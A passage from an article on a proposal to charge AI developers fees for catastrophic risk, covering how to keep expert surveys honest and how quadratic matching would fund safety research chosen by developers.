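A developer might still accept a smaller bonus to save billions in fees. Trout suggests that the government ignore a developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee, though the developer could then exaggerate the danger of its rivals' models. He would also recruit mostly independent experts, fine anyone who colluded and reward whistleblowers. These measures could make the answers more honest, but the answers would still be wrong if most experts made the same mistake.

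The federal government already requires insurers to estimate what hypothetical terrorist attacks would cost them, and Daniel Carpenter argues in AI Frontiers that it should run the same exercise for severe AI risks. This practice would improve insurers' estimates of how much a disaster would cost, but it would do less to settle how likely one is, which is where experts disagree most.

### Spending the money on safety research

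The fees would not have to sit in a fund for victims. Trout would use them to support safety research, with developers choosing the projects. A project's total funding would be

(√a + √b + √c + …)²

where a, b, c and so on are the amounts that different developers give, and the government makes up the difference. If one developer gave $100 million, the project would get $100 million and the government would add nothing. If four developers gave $25 million each, the project would get $400 million, of which the government would pay $300 million.

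The formula favours research that many companies would use, since each would otherwise ignore the benefit to the others. Developers would have reason to choose projects that reduce the danger, because those would lower their future fees. But they might also choose projects that merely impress the experts surveyed, and one company could collect extra money by posing as several donors.

The scheme could cover misuse and misalignment equally well, because the government would charge for the risk without identifying a culprit. It could charge before release for the harm that criminals might later do with a downloadable model. No jurisdiction appears to have adopted it. The closest US programme shares insurers' losses from large terrorist attacks, up to a total of $100 billion a year, but charges them nothing in advance.
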